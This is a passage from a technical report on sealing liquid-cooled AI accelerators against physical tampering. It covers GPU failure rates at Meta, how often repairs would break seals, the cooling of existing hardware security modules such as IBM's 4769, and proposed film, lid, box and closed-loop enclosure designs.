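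Google also routinely filters the coolant, maintains its pressure and checks for corrosion, biological growth and leaks, none of which requires lifting a cold plate. Padilla and Iyengar also call for standard liquid connections at the rack and tray level. With these, a technician can unplug a whole tray and remove it with the cold plates still clamped to the packages, so a seal around the plates would survive.

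A technician has to remove the cold plate when it leaks or clogs, when the thermal interface material under it has worn out, or when the GPU needs to be replaced separately. Failed memory also requires replacing the GPU.

Newer designs give technicians more reasons to lift a cold plate. According to Parker, liquid cools even the networking components in the Rubin generation. A failed network chip that previously had no plate over it may therefore now be under one.

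Frore's LiquidJet Nexus combines several cold plates into one part with no hoses or connectors between them, which Tom's Hardware says makes it less prone to leaks. Fewer leaks would mean fewer repairs, but each repair would uncover more chips, as with Rubin's board-sized plates.

Leaks and worn thermal interface material (TIM) seem to be rare causes of failure so far. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta. Two were due to the cooling system, and one was in a category that combines the thermal interface with its sensor. That category accounted for 6 of 419 interruptions in Meta's earlier run for its Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

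However, those GPUs were probably air-cooled. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because of higher midday temperatures, which would be odd with well-controlled coolant. A liquid-cooled fleet could have more leaks. The runs were also too short to show how TIM ages over five years.

### How often GPUs fail

The Llama 3 run is the most widely cited source on GPU failures. Over 54 days in 2024, a job on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults hit a different GPU, the yearly rate would be:

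220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1 percent

The source gives the 148 faults as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts for all the causes add up to 419. If the percentage were right, there would have been 126 such faults, and the yearly rate would be 8.2 percent. Counting every category of GPU fault in the table would instead raise the rate to about 11 percent.

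These figures are out of date, and newer ones from Meta are lower. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Each server has eight GPUs, so that is about 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 50 of the 678 interruptions and their memory caused 155, together 30 percent. The yearly rate for those two causes is therefore about 3.2 percent.

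Nearly all of the improvement was in the compute dies. By the same calculation, their fault rate fell from 6.1 percent a year to 0.8 percent. Salpekar and colleagues attribute this drop to fixes for specific faults and to aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. The rate for memory fell only from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. Memory is now the main reason a GPU package fails, and later accelerators have more memory.

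Salpekar and colleagues also report a much higher failure rate with 100,000 GPUs, at one failure every 18 minutes, or 29,200 a year. The rate from the smaller job would imply one about every 50 minutes at that scale. They don't explain the difference, though a larger and newer cluster could well be less reliable. If the mix of causes stayed the same, about 8,800 of the yearly failures would be in GPUs or their memory.

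Other operators' figures are harder to convert. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many failures required repair by the vendor. It doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to servers or to single parts. If they refer to eight-GPU servers, and each failure was in a single GPU, the yearly rate would be 3 to 7.5 percent of GPUs.

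New clusters can have much higher failure rates at first. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers fixed recurring problems. Repairs may therefore disturb a site's seals most often in its first months, before inspectors have any record of what is normal there. The operators also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they kept these machines out of large training jobs.

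The sources in BNN Bloomberg's story estimate that an Nvidia GPU lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean 20 to 50 percent need repair each year. They see GPUs that have run around the clock for years, and they count problems as minor as a broken fan. Repair shops also have no reason to underestimate demand, so Meta's figures are a better guide to a well-run site.

These are all failure rates, and technicians could have replaced far fewer GPUs, because one machine can cause many interruptions. For example, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to seven servers. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) mentions that Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for both its AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Publishing that rate would make estimates like the following one much firmer.

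### Seals opened in a year

If a site had 100,000 GPUs, each with a seal around its cold plate that a technician must break to replace the GPU, technicians would break about 3,200 seals a year at Meta's newer rate, or nine a day. At the Llama 3 rate, they would break 9,100 a year, or 25 a day. Both numbers assume that every fault leads to a replacement, so they are upper limits for GPU and memory faults.

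A larger sealed unit contains more parts that can fail. Hardware caused about 78 percent of the interruptions in both of Meta's runs. For servers and racks, the table includes all hardware-caused interruptions, based on the lowest and highest failure rates that Salpekar and colleagues report.

| What one seal encloses | Seals at the site | Openings per year, whole site | Openings per seal per year | GPUs exposed each time |
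|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU and its cold plate | 100,000 | 3,200–9,100 | 0.03–0.09 | 1 |
| A board with two GPUs under one plate | 50,000 | At least 3,200–9,100 | At least 0.06–0.18 | 2 |
| A server with eight GPUs | 12,500 | 8,200–22,800 | 0.7–1.8 | 8 |
| A rack with 72 GPUs | About 1,390 | 8,200–22,800 | 6–16 | 72 |

The numbers for servers and racks are probably too high, because some faults were in network switches and cables outside the server, and others went away after a restart. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. A typical seal around one GPU would stay intact for the hardware's whole life, while technicians would break a seal around a rack every month or two, exposing 72 GPUs each time. Leaving failed parts in place, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would avoid many of those openings.

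Planned maintenance could break more seals than failures do. If an operator replaced the thermal interface material under every cold plate once in five years, technicians would break 20,000 seals a year. At the rates in Meta's two runs, faults in the thermal interface or its sensor would account for only about 15 to 250 a year. A longer-lasting material, such as a phase-change film that doesn't dry out, would therefore prevent many seal breaks even if it cooled no better than paste.

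### What a broken seal proves

A tamper-evident seal is most useful when normal operation should never break it, because an inspector who finds it broken then has good reason to suspect an intrusion. At a site where technicians break thousands of seals a year, a broken seal usually means that a GPU failed.

If an intruder opened ten GPUs in a year when technicians opened 3,200, only about 0.3 percent of the broken seals would be the intruder's. Repair records covering 99 percent of the technicians' work would leave 42 unexplained openings, 32 by technicians and ten by the intruder, so about one in four would be an intrusion. With 9,100 repairs, it would be about one in ten. The inspector could closely examine every GPU with an unexplained opening, but would need to do so every year and trust the records.

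The site owner writes those records, and in many proposals the owner is the one suspected of tampering. A dishonest owner could report a healthy GPU as faulty, open it, alter it and fit a new seal, and every opening would have a documented reason. A corrupt technician could alter a GPU that really had failed, or wait for an accomplice among the customers to request a repair.

The site would also need several thousand replacement seals a year, and anyone who could take one from the storeroom could use it to cover up an intrusion. Numbering the seals and matching each one to the identity key of its GPU would make a missing seal noticeable. Someone independent would still have to watch the repair, or at least inspect the GPU before it was resealed. At 9 to 25 repairs a day, this would be a full-time job for a small team.

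If a tamper-responsive seal permanently disables every GPU under a plate when the plate is lifted, repairs will destroy working hardware. On a board with two GPUs under one plate, replacing a failed GPU would mean losing the healthy one too. With 3,200 to 9,100 repairs a year and $50,000 per GPU, the site would lose $160 million to $455 million worth of working GPUs each year. An authorized way to switch off the response would avoid the loss, but an intruder could try to use it too.

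Most of these problems shrink if technicians never separate the cold plate from the package on site. A factory could seal the plate onto a GPU or a whole board. When a GPU failed, a technician would unplug the hoses and electrical connectors, send back the sealed unit and install another. Nvidia already tends to replace defective GPUs under warranty and has a factory attach Rubin's cold plates.

The inspector would then expect to find no broken seals at the site, and could check that each unit sent away reached the manufacturer with its seal intact. The operator would have to give up quick fixes under the cold plate and keep more spare units. On a board with two GPUs, the operator would also have to send away a working GPU with every failed one.

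## How existing sealed security modules get rid of heat

Banks and government agencies already use hardware security modules, which destroy the secrets they store when someone breaks into them. Manufacturers wrap the circuits in a plastic mesh much like the ones that would overheat an accelerator. The mesh doesn't overheat these modules, mainly because their circuits use about a hundredth as much power as an accelerator.

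### IBM's cryptographic coprocessors

IBM's 4769 is a plug-in server card that does cryptographic work, such as signing documents and processing payments, without exposing the keys. It meets Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. A Level 4 module must be very likely to detect an intrusion from any direction and must erase its unencrypted keys immediately when it does.

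IBM's patent *Electronic package with heat transfer element(s)* describes how such a module can be built. The circuit board sits in a metal box, and a thin film is folded around the box to cover all six sides. Fine lines of carbon-loaded ink run across the film. A circuit inside the box monitors their resistance and erases the keys if someone cuts a line. Polyurethane resin surrounds the film, and an outer case, which can be copper, surrounds the resin. According to CircuitNet, IBM developed this kind of packaging with Gore, a company best known for waterproof fabrics. The 4769 may differ in its details, but its security policy (IBM, 2023) also describes a tamper-detecting envelope.

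In the patent's package, heat has to pass from the chips to the inner box, then through the film, the resin and the outer case to the air, because it has no special exit. The data cable crosses the mesh between two overlapping edges of the film, which presumably leaves no straight path for a probe.

The 4769 draws at most 23.4 watts, according to IBM's installation manual (2021). The server's fans must blow air over the sealed module at at least 300 feet per minute (1.5 meters per second). IBM lists the same maximum power for the older 4767 and, in its *4770 Data Sheet*, for the current model.

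The unchanged rating doesn't prove that heat limits the cards, because a server slot typically supplies no more than 25 watts to a card this small. But according to IBM's patent, the chips inside can become undesirably hot, partly because of the resin, and particularly in newer and more powerful modules.

### Private Machines' sealed computer

The ENFORCER R1, made by the Brooklyn company Private Machines, is an entire computer inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. Its *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) describes an inner metal box that holds the computer, a tamper-sensitive membrane that completely covers that box, and an outer metal box around both. A secure microcontroller constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and erases its keys if the wrong signal comes back.

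Some motherboards on the policy's compatibility list carry 16-core server processors. Intel rates the most powerful of these at about 100 watts, four times the power of IBM's whole card.

However, the ENFORCER's Level 4 certificate applies only while the computer inside is switched off. Turning it on permanently invalidates the certificate and turns a status light blue. This limit probably exists because Private Machines excluded the computer from the certification, leaving only the microcontroller and the enclosure to test, and not because of heat. The certificate is therefore good evidence that the membrane detects intrusions, but not that it keeps doing so around a 100-watt processor.

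HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* makes the broader claim that the ENFORCER SRX1 is the first "cloud-ready server" with Level 4 certification. The SRX1 may be a different version, but a buyer who wanted a certified computer to run programs on would need to check what the certificate covers.

The R1's certificate had a sunset date of May 23, 2026, according to *ENFORCER R1* (2021), a page in the sec-certs database of security certificates. Sec-certs also reports that a successor, the R2, was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard in September 2025.

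*Tamper-proof computer device* (2019), a European patent application that cites earlier work by Private Machines, describes a sealed computer cooled through its metal case. A membrane lines the inside of the case, and the processor's heat sink presses against it. Heat passes through the membrane into the case without crossing any resin. An intruder who drills through the case still hits the membrane, so the heat path doesn't create an unprotected opening.

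### Why the mesh can carry the heat

IBM's card measures 64.4 by 167.65 mm. If the sealed module covers half of it and all 23.4 watts leave through the top, the heat crosses about 5,400 mm² of mesh. The heat flux is then 0.0043 W/mm², about 1/350 of the flux in the earlier example of a 2,400-watt GPU.

The table compares the temperature drop across a single 25-micrometer sheet of plain polyimide. The ENFORCER row assumes that 100 watts leave through one face of a box the size of its motherboard, 170 mm square.

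| Device | Power | Area carrying the heat | Heat flux | Drop across the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | 23.4 W | 5,400 mm² (assumed) | 0.0043 W/mm² | 0.5 °C |
| ENFORCER R1 with a 100 W processor | 100 W | 28,900 mm² (assumed) | 0.0035 W/mm² | 0.4 °C |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 826 mm² | 0.85 W/mm² | 106 °C |
| Example GPU | 2,400 W | 1,600 mm² | 1.5 W/mm² | 188 °C |

The assumed areas could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion. Even the 100-micrometer laminate described earlier would warm the IBM module by only about 2 °C.

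The two kinds of device are allowed to heat up by similar amounts. IBM lets the 4769 run in air as warm as 40 °C, and the card stops working above 83 °C, which leaves a temperature difference of 43 °C across the whole heat path. The equivalent figure for the example GPU is 50 °C. But the IBM card needs to remove only 23.4 watts, so the thermal resistance of its path can be as high as 1.8 °C per watt, nearly 90 times the GPU's.

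IBM's resin is a much bigger obstacle to heat than its mesh. Polyurethane conducts heat about as poorly as polyimide, and a layer 1 mm thick would add about 22 °C if all the heat left through the top. It would add less if some heat also left through the sides and bottom. The same layer would add thousands of degrees on the example GPU.

The metal box around IBM's circuits also helps by spreading the heat over a larger area before it reaches the mesh. If all 23.4 watts came from a single chip 15 mm square and the film lay directly on it, the temperature drop across the film would be 13 °C instead of half a degree.

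An accelerator's designer could try the same approach. Conducting 2,400 watts through one sheet of plain polyimide with a temperature drop of 10 °C would take an area of 30,000 mm², a square about 17 cm on a side. A 100-micrometer mesh would need a square 35 cm on a side. The difficult part is getting the heat that far from the die. By a rough calculation, a copper plate 1 cm thick would need a temperature difference of nearly 100 °C to spread the heat over even the smaller square, so vapor or flowing liquid would have to carry it to the mesh.

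### When heat sets off the alarm

A Level 4 module has to guard against extreme temperatures as well as drilling, because an intruder can use heat or cold to get around its other defenses. According to IBM, the 4769 stops working above 83 °C until it cools, and above 90 °C it erases its secrets within a millisecond and never works again. Cooling it below −38 °C or changing its temperature unreasonably fast also destroys the secrets.

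With those thresholds, a sensor beside an accelerator die that can reach 95 °C in normal use could trigger the destruction of the GPU under heavy load. The designer could raise the upper threshold or put the sensor somewhere cooler, but sudden temperature changes are harder to interpret. A sensor set to tolerate the changes caused by normal jumps in a GPU's power might also fail to detect an intruder using a heat gun.

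IBM's cards need protection from heat and cold during shipping, because a false alarm could permanently disable them. The *4770 Data Sheet* specifies a thermally insulated box with gel packs, since temperatures below −34 °C or above 60 °C could trip the sensors. A $50,000 GPU with similar sensors would need similar care from the factory to the end of its life.

The way a chip sheds heat can also help detect tampering. *Towards package opening detection at power-up by monitoring thermal dissipation* (Toulemont, Chancel and colleagues) examines whether a microcontroller can check its own package by measuring how well it sheds heat. An intruder must remove the plastic around the chip to reach it, which changes how the chip cools. The microcontroller could detect this change when it starts up, before it handles any secrets. An extended version, *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package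 Tampering* (2025), uses temperature sensors already built into a chip.

The idea partly suits accelerators, because it adds nothing to the heat path and GPUs already have temperature sensors. A GPU without its cold plate would heat up almost instantly. But, as with a refitted lid, an intruder could restore good cooling by putting the plate back with fresh thermal interface material (TIM), so the method is better at detecting a package that is still open than one that has been opened and reassembled. It would also have to tolerate ordinary wear in the TIM.

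### Enclosures without batteries

Researchers who study these enclosures have worried more about batteries than heat. If someone removes the batteries that power a 4769's tamper sensors while the server is off, the card loses its keys and never works again.

Obermaier and Immler's *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) argues that batteries make modules heavier, less robust and harder to store and ship. A battery also provides very little power, which limits how sensitively the module can measure its mesh. The survey recommends enclosures based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), a feature whose random manufacturing variations serve as a kind of fingerprint.

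Obermaier and Immler had already helped to design such an enclosure, called B-TREPID. It contains a fine mesh of electrodes, whose electrical capacitances vary slightly from one enclosure to the next. When the device starts up, it checks the mesh for broken or short-circuited electrodes. Then it measures the capacitances and turns them into a cryptographic key, which it uses to decrypt its firmware. Drilling through the enclosure changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer produce the right key. The device doesn't need to store the key or monitor the mesh while it is off.

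Later work made the enclosure easier to manufacture. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* describes a batteryless cover made as a standard flexible circuit board instead of an envelope that requires specialized equipment. On an accelerator, the polyimide normally used in flexible circuits would block too much heat over the dies, so the cover would be better suited to the edge of a cold plate or the underside of the board.

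Eliminating the battery would help with heat in another way. The slides *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) give a temperature range of +10 to +35 °C when describing the drawbacks of batteries. IBM's modules tolerate a wider range, but they can't operate in air above 40 °C. Rubin's coolant enters at 45 °C, so a battery near the cold plate would operate at a higher temperature than these modules were designed for.

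Heat also complicates a capacitance-based key, because the spacing and electrical properties of plastic change with temperature and the device has to recover the same key from slightly different measurements. An accelerator could check the seal at startup, before it gets hot, but it may still be hot if it restarts minutes after running at full power. Allowing for larger variations in the measurements would make the key more reliable but could make small holes harder to detect.

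### Patents for getting more heat out

IBM has patented several ways to remove more heat from a sealed module, but it may never have built or tested them.

The patent that describes the resin-filled package also proposes putting metal blocks between the chips and the lid of the inner box, with a thin layer of thermal interface material (TIM) joining each block to its chip. The blocks replace air, which conducts heat very poorly. Dividing thickness by conductivity gives a 1 mm gap of still air an area thermal resistance of about 38,000 mm²K/W, more than seven times that of the same thickness of resin. The blocks carry heat to the lid, which spreads it before it passes through the mesh.

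All of the added metal stays inside the mesh, so it gives an intruder no new way in. But this also means that the heat still has to cross the plastic, which is the main obstacle for an accelerator. *Tamper-respondent assembly with protective wrap(s) over tamper-respondent sensor(s)* has the same limitation, and it adds a protective wrap over the mesh that the heat must also cross.

A more radical design fills the enclosure with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. *Tamper-proof electronic packages with two-phase dielectric fluid* (Campbell, David and colleagues, 2018) proposes letting the liquid boil on the hot chips. The vapor rises, condenses on a cooler surface and drips back down.

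The fluid also makes intrusions detectable. When a liquid and its vapor share a sealed container, the temperature determines the pressure. If someone makes a hole, air gets in or vapor escapes, and the pressure no longer matches the temperature. A detector measures both and raises an alarm when the pressure is too far from the value expected at that temperature. It can also raise an alarm when the air outside becomes about as hot as the fluid, which would catch someone heating the package. Pressure depends on temperature in this way whether or not the chips are running, but the detector would still need power.

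Campbell and colleagues describe several places for the vapor to condense:

- It can condense on the mesh itself, which lines the inside of the enclosure. The heat still crosses plastic, but the vapor spreads it over a large area with very little temperature drop. This is what a solid copper plate couldn't do for a 2,400-watt GPU.
- It can condense on metal fins that lie over the mesh. The fins give the vapor more surface, and the heat then crosses the film into the enclosure wall.
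- It can leave through a tube, condense in a separate unit outside and return through a second tube. Most of the heat then bypasses the mesh.

The external condenser is the closest of these to ordinary liquid cooling, and it requires two openings. The detector protects them because the tubes and condenser contain the same sealed fluid, so cutting a tube to push a tool through it would change the pressure. A slow leak would change the pressure in much the same way and could cause a false alarm. In a bank's security module, a false alarm might destroy keys that are backed up elsewhere, but an accelerator that disabled itself over a leaking joint would be an expensive loss.

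Boiling also stops working well when a surface gives off too much heat, because a film of vapor covers the surface and keeps the liquid away. For common nonconducting liquids on a plain surface, this happens at roughly 0.2 W/mm², far below the example GPU's 1.5 W/mm². The designer would have to attach a finned or porous metal plate to the die to give the liquid more surface, which would add a joint between the plate and the silicon.

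In another IBM patent, granted in 2023, the heat path and the sensor share the same space. *Tamper-respondent assemblies with porous heat transfer element(s)*, by Higby, Busby and colleagues, combines an enclosure on a circuit board with a pressure sensor and a porous part that conducts heat. A porous metal is presumably useful because heat can flow through its solid parts while gas fills the pores. If the gas were sealed in at a known pressure, a hole drilled anywhere into the metal would change the pressure, and the sensor would detect it.

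This seems the most promising of the patented ideas for a cold plate, because it could detect drilling without any plastic in the heat path. If a layer of porous copper 1 mm thick conducted heat a quarter as well as solid copper, its area thermal resistance would be 10 mm²K/W, and it would raise the example GPU's temperature by 15 °C. That is about as much as a mediocre extra joint would add, and less than a tenth of the temperature drop across one sheet of polyimide. A thinner layer would add less, and a manufacturer could avoid adding another joint by building the pores into the cold plate itself.

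The sensor would have to distinguish a puncture from the pressure changes that occur when the GPU heats the sealed gas. The sealed part would also have to cover every route to the dies. An intruder who lifted the whole cold plate without puncturing it would leave the pressure unchanged, so the joint around the plate's edge would need its own seal.

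## Proposed ways to seal a liquid-cooled accelerator

Researchers who want to seal AI accelerators mostly treat cooling as an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says enclosures are hard to build because heat and very fast data links have to cross their walls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, notes that much of the research on physical tampering concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts. It concludes that adapting secure enclosures may take substantial work. Its co-author Vincent Immler has experience with such enclosures, having helped design the batteryless B-TREPID.

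Petrie and Aarne go further and describe several ways to remove the heat. They guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept 1 to 2 percent in extra costs, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with high-level political support. By Frore's estimates, a micrometer of glass over the dies would stay within the 1 to 2 percent limit, while an extra joint would be acceptable only with high-level political support.

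### A film on the back of the die

Heat rules out a plastic mesh between the die and the cold plate, but not fine metal wires between films of glass or ceramic. According to Petrie and Aarne, existing enclosures detect damage to their wires by measuring either electrical resistance, which jumps when a wire is cut, or capacitance, which shifts when something disturbs the space around the wire.

Suppose a manufacturer covered the 1,600 mm² of compute silicon in the 2,400-watt example with copper wires 1 micrometer thick and 10 micrometers wide, set 10 micrometers apart, with a micrometer of glass above and below. The heat would cross 2 to 3 micrometers of glass, which would make the GPU 2 to 3 °C hotter. The wires would total 80 meters, and any hole wider than about 30 micrometers would completely cut at least one of them. If the manufacturer divided them into 100 equal lengths, each would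 have a resistance of about 1,400 ohms, which is easy to measure.

An intruder who connects a bypass around a section of wire before cutting it is harder to detect. Bypassing 1 millimeter of an 80-centimeter wire lowers its resistance by about 0.1 percent, and warming the wire by a third of a degree would cancel that change. The circuit would therefore have to compare the resistance of neighboring wires, which are at nearly the same temperature. Measuring capacitance looks less promising here, because the metal cold plate is only tens of micrometers away and the gap changes as the thermal interface material (TIM) ages.

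The wires also need a connection to the circuits on the other side of the die. Memory stacks contain vertical wires through the silicon, but a compute die usually doesn't, so the manufacturer would have to add some or run a connection around the die's edge.

The back of the die is its least protected part. Jonathan H of TamperSec, a startup that develops enclosures for AI hardware, writes in the forum thread *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* that almost no chips have conductive traces or any other protection there. From the back, an intruder can reach the transistors without passing through the layers of wiring on the front.

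Jonathan H expects attacks from the back of the chip to become harder as chipmakers move power wiring to that side, a change that doesn't depend on seal designers. In chips built this way, the side with the power wiring usually faces the circuit board, and the cooler presses on a supporting piece of silicon bonded over the signal wiring. An attacker coming from above would then reach the signal wiring before the transistors.

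The main advantage of a film is that it wouldn't interfere with repairs, which number in the thousands each year at a large site. A technician could lift the cold plate, wipe off the old TIM and fit a new plate without breaking the seal. The film would need a hard top surface to survive the wiping, and a corrosion-resistant coating if the TIM is liquid metal.

But a film protects only the surface it covers. An intruder could still approach from the sides or through the circuit board, and each memory stack would need its own film. Petrie and Aarne think getting past a chip-scale enclosure would probably take advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at a very small scale. They suggest adding a larger enclosure to make it difficult to position such tools.

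Only the chip's manufacturer could add the film at reasonable cost, so this option would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but it is too late to achieve that with a change to the die.

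### A lid or cold plate as part of the seal

A manufacturer could instead make the metal above the dies part of the security boundary. Hardly any heat crosses the rim of a lid or cold plate, so a strip of ordinary plastic mesh there could join the metal to the stiffener ring or the circuit board. Lifting the metal would tear the strip.

A sealed lid is the easier version to maintain, because technicians could still remove the cold plate above it. On a B200 or a Rubin GPU, which already has a lid, the seal would add no thermal resistance. Judging by TSMC's tests, adding a lid and its second layer of thermal interface material to a lidless package would make the example GPU 14 to 17 °C hotter, about as much as a mediocre extra joint would.

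An intruder could avoid the rim by drilling through the top of the lid. To detect that, the manufacturer could put the same glass-and-copper film on the underside of the lid, where it would again add only 2 to 3 °C. The lid is a separate part, so a supplier could make and test the film without touching the expensive silicon. The film's wires would need contacts at the rim, where the mesh strip would also connect.

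Sealing the cold plate directly to a lidless package keeps the best heat path, with only one layer of TIM between the chip and the plate. But replacing the TIM would break the seal, so the GPU and its plate would have to be replaced together.

The coolant could help to detect drilling, because the channels in a cold plate lie above the dies and a hole drilled down through them would let coolant out. Quick disconnects trap coolant in the plate when someone unplugs the hoses, and a small pressure sensor could continue to monitor it. The plate would need a small gas-filled bellows, because one degree of warming raises the pressure in a rigid container completely full of water by several bar. The sensor would also detect an intruder draining the plate before drilling.

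*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests another defense, in which components check each other's identifiers and refuse to work with parts they weren't paired with. A cold plate could carry a small chip with its own key, and the GPU could refuse to start under a different plate. This would stop an intruder who damages the original plate and fits a copy, but not one who moves the plate's chip to the copy. The report cites news from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers, the kind of modification that pairing is meant to prevent.

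The underside needs protection too. Little heat leaves that way, so a plastic mesh under the circuit board would not interfere with cooling. However, the board carries up to 2,400 watts of power into the package, and the mesh would have to leave room for the power connections and data links.

### A box with hoses through the wall

Enclosing both the package and the cold plate in a box leaves the manufacturer's heat path unchanged. The coolant carries the heat out through hoses in the box's wall, so the main design question is how large the holes for the hoses must be.

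flow = power ÷ (heat capacity of the coolant × temperature rise)

Nvidia's mixture of water and glycol absorbs about 4 kilojoules per liter for each degree it warms. If it enters at 45 °C and leaves at 55 °C, removing 2,400 watts of heat takes 3.6 liters a minute. This flow rate is at the top of the range that parts of the industry have agreed on for 2,400 watts.

At 1.5 meters a second, a moderate speed for coolant in a small tube, this flow needs a bore of about 7 millimeters. The box would have two such holes, for supply and return, each about as wide as a pencil. Air moving at 5 meters a second and warming by 15 °C would need openings of about 270 cm² each to carry the same heat, nearly 700 times the area. The smaller openings make a liquid-cooled box much easier to seal than an air-cooled one, although liquid cooling makes the silicon itself harder to seal.

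The holes are also less useful to an intruder than they seem, because they lead into the plumbing, not the dry space around the chip. Anyone pushing a tool up a hose would still have to cut through the wall of the tube or the cold plate from inside. Any coolant in the loop would then leak into the box and set off an ordinary leak detector.

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a barrier in the coolant path that lets liquid through but leaves no straight route for tools. For instance, three metal plates with 200 half-millimeter holes each, offset so that no holes line up, would have about the same open area as the tube. By a rough estimate, they would reduce the coolant pressure by less than 0.1 bar. The plates shouldn't be the first part to clog, because the channels in Rubin's cold plate are only 0.1 millimeters apart and its coolant already needs fine filtering.

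The walls still need a sensor. The plastic mesh used in IBM's security modules would work, because the coolant carries away nearly all of the heat before it reaches the walls. An anti-tamper radio could also be used. It sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measures their reflections, which change if someone opens the box or inserts a probe.

The first version of this radio relied on an intruder being unable to predict how tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) argues that a determined attacker might copy or simulate the enclosure to work out that effect. The paper combines the radio with a panel that can electronically change how it reflects the waves, which should make the signal harder to predict. It also addresses how to get the waves to every part of a box that already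 contains a computer.

Radio sensing suits retrofitting because it doesn't require wrapping a mesh around existing hardware. It may work especially well in a fanless tray, which has no spinning blades to disturb the radio waves, but plastic hoses full of moving, warming water could disturb them too. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite was tested only with metal probes, and a plastic or ceramic tool would probably be harder to detect.

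Petrie and Aarne note that a batteryless mesh may take seconds to generate a key from its physical properties, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless another sensor is also running. Losing the key protects the secrets encrypted with it, but it doesn't necessarily disable the GPU. The designer could encrypt firmware that the GPU needs to run, but one leaked copy of the firmware might unlock every GPU of that model.

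To service a sealed box, an operator would unplug the hoses and cables and replace the whole unit. This matches how Nvidia already handles many defective GPUs, but the operator couldn't fix a clogged cold plate or a failed power regulator on site. The cold plate and TIM inside would have to last as long as the GPU.

### A closed loop inside the box

Petrie and Aarne suggest circulating the coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure, so that it doesn't have to pass through the wall. A liquid-to-liquid heat exchanger at the wall would transfer the loop's heat to the building's coolant. Data centers already use such exchangers between the building's water and the coolant in their racks.

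A heat exchanger needs a temperature difference to work, which makes the silicon hotter by the same amount. If coolant flows at 3.6 liters a minute on both sides and in opposite directions, the difference is the same all the way along:

temperature difference = power ÷ (heat transfer coefficient × area)

A compact plate exchanger might transfer 4,000 watts per square meter for each degree of temperature difference between the two coolants. It would need 0.12 m² of surface to move 2,400 watts with a difference of 5 °C, which would fit in a stack of thin plates about the size of a thick paperback. The building's coolant would still enter at 45 °C, but the coolant reaching the cold plate would be at 50 °C. Doubling the surface area would reduce the difference to 2.5 °C.

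Frore estimates that an extra 5 °C would reduce the GPU's output per watt by about 7 percent. The operator could avoid this loss by supplying coolant at 40 °C instead of 45 °C, which outdoor radiators can do for much of the year in many places.

Spreading the heat over such a large area also makes plastic usable again. The heat flux through the exchanger would be only 0.02 W/mm², compared with 1.5 W/mm² at the die. A 25-micrometer sheet of plain polyimide over the whole surface would add 2.5 °C, and a 100-micrometer mesh would add about 10 °C. The manufacturer would have to bond or clamp the plates together, because brazing would destroy the plastic.

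The mesh may be unnecessary, however, because an intruder who drilled through the exchanger would puncture the inner loop, and a sensor could detect the pressure change. IBM's patented enclosure with boiling liquid relies on a similar check.

With a closed loop, only power and data have to cross the wall. The main drawback is lower reliability. The box needs its own pump, and if that pump failed, it would stop a working GPU, and nobody could repair the pump without breaking the seal. Pushing 3.6 liters a minute against 1 bar takes only 6 watts before losses, so the designer could include a spare pump. The coolant would also have to last for years without anyone filtering it or topping up the chemicals that prevent corrosion. Sealed loops in household refrigerators run for decades, but they don't have to force liquid through channels the width of a hair.

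### Sealed trays and racks with spares

A larger enclosure can use the same hoses or heat exchangers with fewer changes to the hardware inside. Petrie and Aarne think it would be easiest to deploy if it matched the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. It would also need wider coolant pipes. Together, 72 GPUs at 2,400 watts each need about 260 liters of coolant a minute, which requires two pipes with a bore of 6 centimeters at the same flow speed. An attacker could fit more elaborate tools through pipes that wide, so a barrier inside them would matter more.

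Less data leaves the larger boundary, so less has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 11 percent of an H100's computing power for all traffic between the GPU and its memory, 3 percent for the fast links to other GPUs, and 0.5 percent for the slower link to the rest of the server. A seal around a rack keeps the memory and most of the fast links inside. Dedicated encryption circuits would lower all three figures.

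The main problem with a rack that nobody may open is that failed parts cannot be replaced. Petrie and Aarne propose installing spares, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. At Meta's newer failure rate of 3.2 percent a year, about 7 of the 72 GPUs in a rack would fail within three years, which is roughly the useful life that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes for an accelerator. At the older Llama 3 rate of 9.1 percent a year, about 17 would fail.

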